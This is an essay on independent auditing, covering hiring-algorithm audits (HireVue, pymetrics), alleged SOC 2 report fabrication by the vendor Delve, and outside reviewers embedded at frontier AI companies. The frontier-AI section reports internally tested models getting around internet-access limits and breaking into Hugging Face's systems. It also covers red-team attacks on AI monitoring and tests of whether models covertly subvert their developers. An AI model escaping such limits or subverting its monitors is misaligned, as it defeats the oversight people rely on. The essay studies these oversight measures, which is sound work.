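HireVue's software scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and short games. In 2020 the company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to audit it. ORCAA is led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. The audit covered one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. These scored applicants on qualities such as communication and adaptability, then ranked them. The top group went on to an interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

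ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documentation and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then helped HireVue decide which concerns were most serious and plan what to do about them. ORCAA did not examine the code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

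The conversation did uncover a problem. HireVue's software sent about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically. This closed the gap in referrals, but it does not show that the candidates got fairer scores. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own statement that it had made the changes.

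Under ForHumanity's rules, planning remedies with a client is pre-audit work. HireVue announced that it would keep working with ORCAA to improve its products, so in any later audit ORCAA would have been reviewing some of its own work.

The public argument was about how HireVue quoted the audit. ORCAA's first main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In a press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, so the quotation began "[HireVue] assessments". ORCAA's report used "the assessments" to mean the ready-made ones it had looked at, but "HireVue assessments" could mean everything the company sold. In *Industry leadership*, published the same day, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), put the company's name inside the quotation without brackets.

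HireVue also called the audited use "representative". ORCAA had written that this use was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and that the audit was not comprehensive. ORCAA had not covered the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict performance in a particular job. HireVue named the audited use in its press release but left out these warnings.

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit. In a Fast Company article, which Low (2021) reposted in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, he argued that ORCAA had not examined the products that drew the most criticism, including those that analysed applicants' faces. Engler could not quote the report to prove this because HireVue only let people download it if they agreed not to share it. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing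 startups need to succeed* also mentions a legal agreement.

HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent, because anyone could get the report and the press release specified the use case. It said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and had faced no limits on access. It also defended the word "representative", saying the audited assessment overlapped substantially with the ones most candidates take. O'Neil said she could not comment.

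It is unclear who wanted the audit to be so narrow. Engler wrote that ORCAA had proposed a more holistic examination, but ORCAA's published report doesn't mention this, only that ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case. Either way, HireVue's defence of the word "representative" is weak, because a reader of the press release would not have guessed that ORCAA had warned against that word.

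ORCAA's own wording was not careful enough either. It wrote in its report that HireVue ensures "every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard" on race, ethnicity, gender and age. ORCAA had studied the documents for only one use, so it could not vouch for every assessment. It also wrote that the voluntary audit was evidence that HireVue cares about fairness, which is closer to a judgment of the company's character than an audit conclusion.

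Others overstated the audit's result when they repeated it. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reported that ORCAA said HireVue had "passed its audit", although ORCAA's report does not give a pass or fail. HR Brew did include the warning that the audit was not comprehensive.

Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) gave HireVue some credit for being among the first companies to bring in an outside auditor. That credit is fair, and the audit probably improved the product, but an audit can help a company and still give outsiders little reason to trust its software.

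### Pymetrics and Northeastern University

Pymetrics had job applicants play 12 short games and compared their play with that of a client's best employees. It promised that every model it released would meet the four-fifths rule, with no impact ratio below 0.8. In 2020 it paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this promise.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how they tried to stay independent. They also published the contract, in which Northeastern University and pymetrics agreed on several safeguards:

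- **Payment:** Pymetrics paid $104,465 to the university, not to the auditors personally.
- **Secrecy:** The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned.
- **Publication:** They could publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to start fixing the problem. Pymetrics could ask them to remove proprietary information but could not otherwise edit the report.
- **Publicity:** Pymetrics had to describe the relationship accurately, and could distribute the final report only in full and unedited.

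The publicity rule addressed the problem that arose at HireVue a few months later. Under it, a company would have struggled to call a use case "representative" when its auditor had written otherwise.

The payment terms protected the audit's independence slightly less than the auditors suggested. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that pymetrics made all payments "up-front". Under the contract, the last third was due within 30 days after the work ended on 31 July 2020, and the final report within 60 days. Pymetrics could therefore pay in full before it saw the findings, and the 2021 paper confirms that it did. But if pymetrics had thought during the summer that the audit was going badly, it would still have held a third of the money.

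Wilson explains in *Algorithm Audits* that the lead auditor also signed an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. The agreement protected the company's trade secrets, but it would not reassure a reader who worried that an auditor might hope for a job at pymetrics.

The auditors had much better access than ORCAA had used. They received the source code, the records of seven completed client projects, and the full data for one of them. They then investigated five questions:

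| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as promised?** | Read the code | Yes, for men and women and for five racial or ethnic groups |
| **Do the models use sex or race to score people?** | Checked the code and training data | No, only to test the finished model |
| **Could a client get a biased model past the test?** | Fed in manipulated data about a client's employees | They tried and failed |
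| **Could pymetrics' own staff release a biased model?** | Reviewed the release procedure | The software would not stop them, but a second data scientist had to approve each model |
| **Does filling in missing data distort the test?** | Repeated the test with other methods | Some groups had more missing data, but the model still met the rule |

The fourth answer depended most on judgement. A data scientist could upload a model without running the bias test, because the final system did not repeat the test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague. The auditors considered this reasonable protection and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to the limits they listed.

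One of those limits was that the auditors had to trust pymetrics. The company drew the random sample of client projects, and the auditors assumed that it had supplied genuine code and data. They did watch a data scientist build and release a model, and what they saw matched the code they had reviewed. They also worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up, so the company might have been able to see the secret tests as they ran, though there is no sign that it did.

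The auditors could not directly check whether the people in pymetrics' bias tests resembled real applicants. The test group consisted of past players of its games who had volunteered their sex and race. Pymetrics supplied an internal study suggesting that relying on these volunteers did not skew the group, and the auditors found it somewhat reassuring.

### Criticism of the narrow questions

Before the audit began, the auditors agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of sex and race. Suppose that 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 White men and 100 White women apply, and the software passes 60, 40, 40 and 60 of them, respectively. Men and women both pass at a rate of 50%, as do Black and White applicants, so the ratio of pass rates is 1 for both sex and race. Yet Black women pass at two thirds the rate of Black men. The pymetrics audit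 would have missed this gap because it did not test such combinations, which New York's bias audits must now report.

Pymetrics had expressed interest in testing combinations of groups but left them out for a legal reason. Regulators did not recognise these combinations, and the company could have faced a dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard that was not in the rules.

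The choice of rule is also open to criticism. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They consider it a crude test that will often flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. A pass therefore shows only that pymetrics' hiring models met the company's chosen standard, not that they were lawful.

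The auditors also did not examine whether the games were relevant to job performance. They said that, as computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge this. It may be the most important question for a rejected applicant. Software that picked people at random would satisfy the four-fifths rule in a large enough group.

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler compared the two audits and found the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's. He objected that it did not disclose bias statistics for finished models. The published paper charts the ratio for one model, but readers cannot tell whether the others barely cleared 0.8 or were close to 1. Engler also noted that the pymetrics auditors were academics with other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on clients. That fits his argument about incentives, though two audits are too few to test it.

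Critics might also object that four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The audit team wrote the earlier final report alone, so that report is the better source for the auditors' own view. However, at pymetrics' request, the team redacted the section on how the company trains its models.

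I think the narrow scope is defensible because the auditors published a long list of what they had left out, but later readers may forget the list. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reviewed the audit and concluded that all the answers indicated "an adherence to accountability" by pymetrics. That conclusion is much broader than the audit's finding that the company's code did what its documents described.

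### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, mostly of data security rather than AI. Its best-known product is for SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. The case is relevant to AI audits because Delve is a pre-audit provider, and the central allegation is that it also did the auditors' work.

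DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous employee of a Delve customer, wrote *Delve* after comparing notes with people at other customers. DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and sent customers to firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms.

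DeepDelver's first-hand account describes Delve's platform as offering ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents for customers to accept. Delve also provided a public "trust page" for each customer. According to DeepDelver, the page listed a full set of security measures, including data-recovery exercises that the customer never carried out, before the customer had done any work.

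The rest comes from a spreadsheet of customers' audit reports that leaked. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises an analysis of it:

- Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical standard text, with the same grammatical errors.
- All 259 reports on how controls had worked over a period of time gave the auditor's conclusions in identical words, with the same word missing from one sentence.
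- Some conclusions allegedly existed before the period they covered had ended.

The repeated wording suggests a common source but does not show whether Delve or an audit firm wrote it. Auditors use standard language, and a typing error in a template will appear in every report based on it. Conclusions written too early would be much more damaging than repeated wording, because nobody can honestly report how a control worked in a month that has not happened yet. The auditors' working papers could help to settle the matter by showing who ran which tests and when, as they did in the case against BF Borgers.

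Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consisted of standard templates. It also says customers can choose their own auditors and the firms in its network are widely used.

The first part of that reply describes how the roles should work but does not address the charge that Delve drafted the opinions. Whether the reply about templates holds depends on what the documents contained. A blank form for board minutes is a template, but minutes that record a discussion nobody had are false evidence once a company submits them, regardless of who wrote them.

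DeepDelver's account also reflects badly on customers. The writer's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

### The accountancy profession's response

Accountants were worried about compliance vendors before DeepDelver's post. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* describes an alert from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, that some vendors listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed accountancy firms. It also warns of self-review when an audit relies on information that the vendor's tool generated. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* added that auditors' independence could be questioned if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the vendor promises clients a good result.

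More detailed guidance followed in April, in the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026). It does not mention Delve, so it is not a finding on the allegations. It identifies several arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence or compliance with professional standards:

- The auditor gets a large share of its clients from one vendor, even if no money changes hands.
- The vendor may observe the audit or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
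- The vendor sets the deadline, or sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.
- A ban on "disparaging" the vendor keeps the auditor from telling the client about a problem.

Auditors who cannot reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level should turn down the work. They may also have to disclose referral fees to the client in writing, and they remain responsible for misleading advertising even if they leave the advertising to the vendor. The article gives a promised "100% pass rate" as an example of advertising that the profession's code may prohibit.

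This is more useful than ForHumanity's rule against "excessive" referrals because it names contract terms that an inspector could look for. But it doesn't limit the share of clients that may come from one vendor, and it relies on auditors to judge how serious their own conflicts are. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people are bad at this.

In May, the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reported that the AICPA had been monitoring firms that use vendors' platforms to produce large numbers of SOC 2 reports. The new guidance is for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. KPMG, which sells SOC 2 audits, advises customers in a guide also called *Beyond the Checkbox* to ask auditors about business ties to vendors. It also suggests checking how the auditor tested each control, since one example of a security alert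 does not show that the company dealt with alerts all year.

### Where each audit came into dispute

| Step | HireVue | Pymetrics | Delve, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | One use, with conflicting accounts of who narrowed it | Fairness standard off limits by agreement | Same standard risks for every customer |
| **Payment** | Company paid a consultancy | Company paid a university | Auditors depended on the vendor for clients |
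| **Evidence** | Documents and interviews | Code and data, taken on trust as genuine | Fabricated before the auditor saw it |
| **Conclusion** | Partly broader than the work behind it | Limited to the five questions | Written by the vendor |
| **Publicity** | Auditor's warnings left out | Contract required accuracy | Security measures listed that did not exist |

Different failures need different remedies. HireVue could have issued the same press release even if a regulator had chosen and paid ORCAA. A publicity clause like Northeastern's would have been a better safeguard, especially if it let the auditor correct the company in public. But such a clause would do little about an auditor who signs whatever a vendor sends. Dealing with such an auditor requires someone to inspect the working papers and repeat some of the tests.

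Payment was a concern in all three cases, but nobody has shown that it changed a conclusion in the HireVue or pymetrics audits. In the Delve case, the concern was the vendor's referrals more than the fee for any one audit.

These cases cannot show how common such problems are. The HireVue and pymetrics cases became public because the companies released their reports, and the Delve case because of a leak of 494 reports, all concerning that one vendor's customers. The Markup reported in 2021 that confidentiality agreements covered almost all audit reports. Some companies avoid audits altogether. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared that an audit would find a problem the company could not fix, and that the company could then no longer claim ignorance. Estimating a failure rate would require a random sample of audits, including unpublished ones, and a second auditor to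 repeat the work.

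## Outside reviewers at frontier AI companies

Unlike a hiring tool, which does little harm until an employer uses it, a frontier AI model can do harm before release, because developers use their most capable models for their own research and coding, often long before releasing them. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

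### Why reviewers need to examine the company

Many of the risks depend on the systems around a model. Software that monitors a company's AI agents for bad behaviour is of little use if it misses half the places where the agents run, or if nobody reads its alerts. In March 2026 an employee of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing the model alone would not have revealed them, because they were in the monitoring system.

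*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for judging one part as if it were the whole. For example, a model might refuse every request to help with hacking but be stored on servers that thieves can access. The paper therefore recommends that audits cover software, computing hardware and governance together. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine how the company makes safety decisions, since managers facing a release date may press the safety team to narrow its checks or approve a model early.

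METR has tried reviewing companies instead of single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning these models write out before answering. The companies also gave METR information on how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. The companies decided what non-public information the public report could contain.

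### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of this kind. Several co-authors came from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and would gain from more demand for outside reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* replaces the accountants' two levels of assurance with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

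| Level | What the auditor examines and takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
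| **AAL-3** | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | The same, with enough verification to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company states that it monitors all internal use of its newest model. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and accept the company's description of the monitoring. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview the staff who run the monitor and compare the monitor's records with a list of projects. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had invented the records or left projects off the list. Audits at higher levels take longer and cost more.

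The recommended baseline is modest because every frontier developer would only need to match what the best of them already allowed. Even AAL-2 would not rule out a company deliberately misleading its auditor. "AAL-2" on a report indicates how thoroughly the auditor investigated, not how safe the company is.

Models can change every few weeks, a problem the levels do not solve. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes deep reviews at intervals, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. Each conclusion would list the assumptions behind it and lapse once any of them stopped being true.

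The paper also proposes four safeguards for the auditor's independence:

- **Finances:** Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- **Contracts:** Standard terms keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- **Cooling-off periods:** People wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.
- **Payment:** The field urgently looks for ways to make auditors less dependent on fees from the companies they audit.

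A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors. Nobody has yet created one for frontier AI, so as of late 2026 outside reviews are governed by contracts between each company and its reviewers.

### From short visits to desks in the building

The first outside reviewers to work inside frontier companies had little time. The review at Anthropic in March lasted three weeks, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators at OpenAI could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

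In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access soon afterwards. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because the pledge says "or", a company can keep it without being audited.

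Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

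| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December |
| **Subject** | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
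| **Access** | Internal tools, on company equipment in its offices | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and transcripts |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
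| **Publication** | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

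### Who chose and who paid

Each company chose its own reviewers. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce employees, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to do some vetting before it gives outsiders access to its models, but it should not be able to use a security check to keep out a known critic. That would be harder if the company published how many people it rejected and the general reason for each rejection.

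Outside reviewers are funded in different ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR has other income, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Companies have also given METR model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

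Accenture, by contrast, gets a fee from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to afford to lose one client. METR does not have the same fee problem, but it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, which is a kind of operational dependence.

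### What the reviewers may see and print

"Employee-like" describes the Anthropic arrangement better than the OpenAI ones. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

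Apollo's rules on conversations could be the most restrictive part. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If Apollo can't access the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps one employee's mistake from misleading the public, but it also lets OpenAI decide which unproved statements reach the report. An engineer with a complaint about a manager would also have good reason not to speak to Apollo. OpenAI told NPR that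 assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is just as awkward, because internal use is one of the main reasons to have reviewers inside the company. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public would not learn of it from the report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it will receive the full text.

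OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that engineers are still fixing. But delays do more harm here than in most audits, because a finding about a model is much less useful once the company replaces that model.

Both companies have agreed to let reviewers tell the public about the restrictions they worked under, a useful safeguard that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe these conditions using AEF-1, a standard form from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors use the same form, readers could compare reviews at different companies, which would be a first step towards the standard terms that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes.

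### METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. For its first review, in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 it read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but in need of more analysis in some places.

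The sharper disagreement was over the risk that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of the process. In May, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR had two main objections.

The first objection concerned a survey of how people at Anthropic used the company's models. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the survey framed them poorly. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The second objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

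METR judged some of Anthropic's evidence from summaries. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, none of which the public could see. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

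METR had much better access when it reviewed the August report. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for this risk.

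The two findings are compatible. An early warning should come while the danger is still low, and a company that notices it late loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide. METR did not say the threshold had definitely been crossed, so the dispute is over how to interpret uncertain evidence.

Readers cannot settle that dispute for themselves. On the same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on its own investigation and covering a more recent period. METR could state its main conclusions on risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the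 redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

This problem will probably recur in every review of the same subject. The best evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is likely to reveal how the company does it, which its competitors would like to know. A redaction can therefore be legitimate and still leave the public relying almost entirely on METR's word.

The main change between May and November was that METR went from criticising an argument on paper to gathering evidence inside the company. NPR reports that the November assessment also raised concern outside Anthropic about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

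### Audits or evaluations

An audit, as defined at the start, needs an outside party, written criteria and a conclusion that others may rely on. METR's reviews come from an outside party, at least in that METR is a separate organisation, and they end in clear public conclusions. It is harder to show that they meet the requirement for written criteria.

METR's method includes asking whether a report gives adequate information and whether its analysis is rigorous. But these criteria call for judgement, much like a journal referee's, and another competent reviewer could apply them differently. The early-warning threshold is closer to an audit criterion, since Anthropic set it and METR checked the company's models against it. Even with extensive access, though, the strongest conclusion METR could reach was "plausible". Carrier and Brown would not call that an audit, because they require rules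 that give a conclusive yes or no.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to call outside reviews of AI companies "audits". She took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore thinks outside reviewers should work like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, academics could join the debate over standards, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are.

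The November assessment did only moderately well on that last test. Outsiders can see that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, but they cannot check whether METR read the redacted evidence correctly.

Apollo wants to move towards auditing sooner. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The pilot at OpenAI is an early attempt, with four claims:

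1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, someone could detect it.

These claims are much better than "our models are safe", but they can't all be checked equally well. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the result depends on what the monitors recorded. The second claim depends on the meaning of "strong", and an evaluator whose tests provoked nothing could always have used stronger ones. Cotra's objection therefore applies to some claims more than others.

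For now, most of these arrangements are evaluations, with some verification of particular claims. Apollo's is the closest to an audit and Goodfire's the furthest from one, since Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Under the accountants' standard, work for the company itself is advice. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The work may be very valuable, but Goodfire would be reviewing itself if it later assessed safeguards it had helped to design.

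None of the reviews would reach AAL-4. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, because it gives METR more non-public information and extends beyond a single model. The OpenAI pilots give reviewers unusual access, but only to narrow subjects, so even all four together would not cover the whole company.

### Learning from access that companies can withdraw

Voluntary access has already produced results that waiting for agreed criteria would have delayed. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring after attacking it for three weeks. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. Both companies could then fix weaknesses they had missed. The pilots also reveal practical problems. Before the Transluce agreement, few people outside the industry would have thought to ask whether a reviewer may publish results on an internal-only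 model.

Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that companies start now, and propose terms well beyond the current ones. Reviewers would work continuously, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The company would have to give reasons for refusing a request. Reviewers would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, and the company would publish its response. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and in the worst cases to the government. A four-month or six-week pilot cannot meet these terms, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment early in 2027.

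The case against relying on such access is that the company can end it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

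The comparison with banks is weak because bank examiners have legal powers. Refusing a fee also does not make a reviewer independent of the company. METR and Transluce need access to frontier models for the research that their donors support, so a company could punish an unwelcome report by not inviting them back. Ghanem and Al-Bander reserve their top grade for auditors whom a third party appoints and pays, with access that the auditee cannot refuse, and no reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI has such an arrangement.

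But Gyges goes too far in writing that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR more access in October. X, by contrast, replaced its auditor after a critical report, even though the law required it to be audited. One example is not enough to conclude that Anthropic would always tolerate criticism. METR's criticism also did the company relatively little harm, because METR still agreed in November that the risk was low.

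A harder case would arise if a reviewer concluded, a week before a profitable release, that the model was too dangerous to use. A contract could prepare for that by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the reviewer reports, and by letting the reviewer go to a regulator if the company breaks the contract. Under its published terms, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but no further.

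## How recent AI laws define an independent audit

METR and the other reviewers at frontier companies work under contracts that the companies can decline to renew. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to have a yearly audit but sets few conditions on who may carry it out. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but do not require anyone to be audited. The European Union's older AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own systems and requires the rest to use an outside body.

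| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act, where it requires an outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must be audited** | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody, under these two laws | Providers of some biometric systems and some regulated products |
| **Who chooses and pays** | The developer | The auditee | The provider, except that a public authority checks biometric systems meant for the police |
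| **Barred ties** | A financial interest in either direction, or a fee that depends on the result | Auditing one's own work, interests likely to impair independence, and some recent employment | Designing, selling or advising on such systems |
| **Yardstick** | The law's duties and the developer's own safety framework | State law, with recognised standards where they exist | The AI Act's requirements |
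| **Who is sure to see the full report** | The developer | The auditee | The provider, and authorities on request |
| **After a bad result** | A possible fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Nothing automatic | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
| **Start** | January 2028 | Designation rules by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer's own framework

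The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Illinois is the first state with an AI law that requires third-party audits. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the act the only such law in the US, but New York City also requires bias audits.

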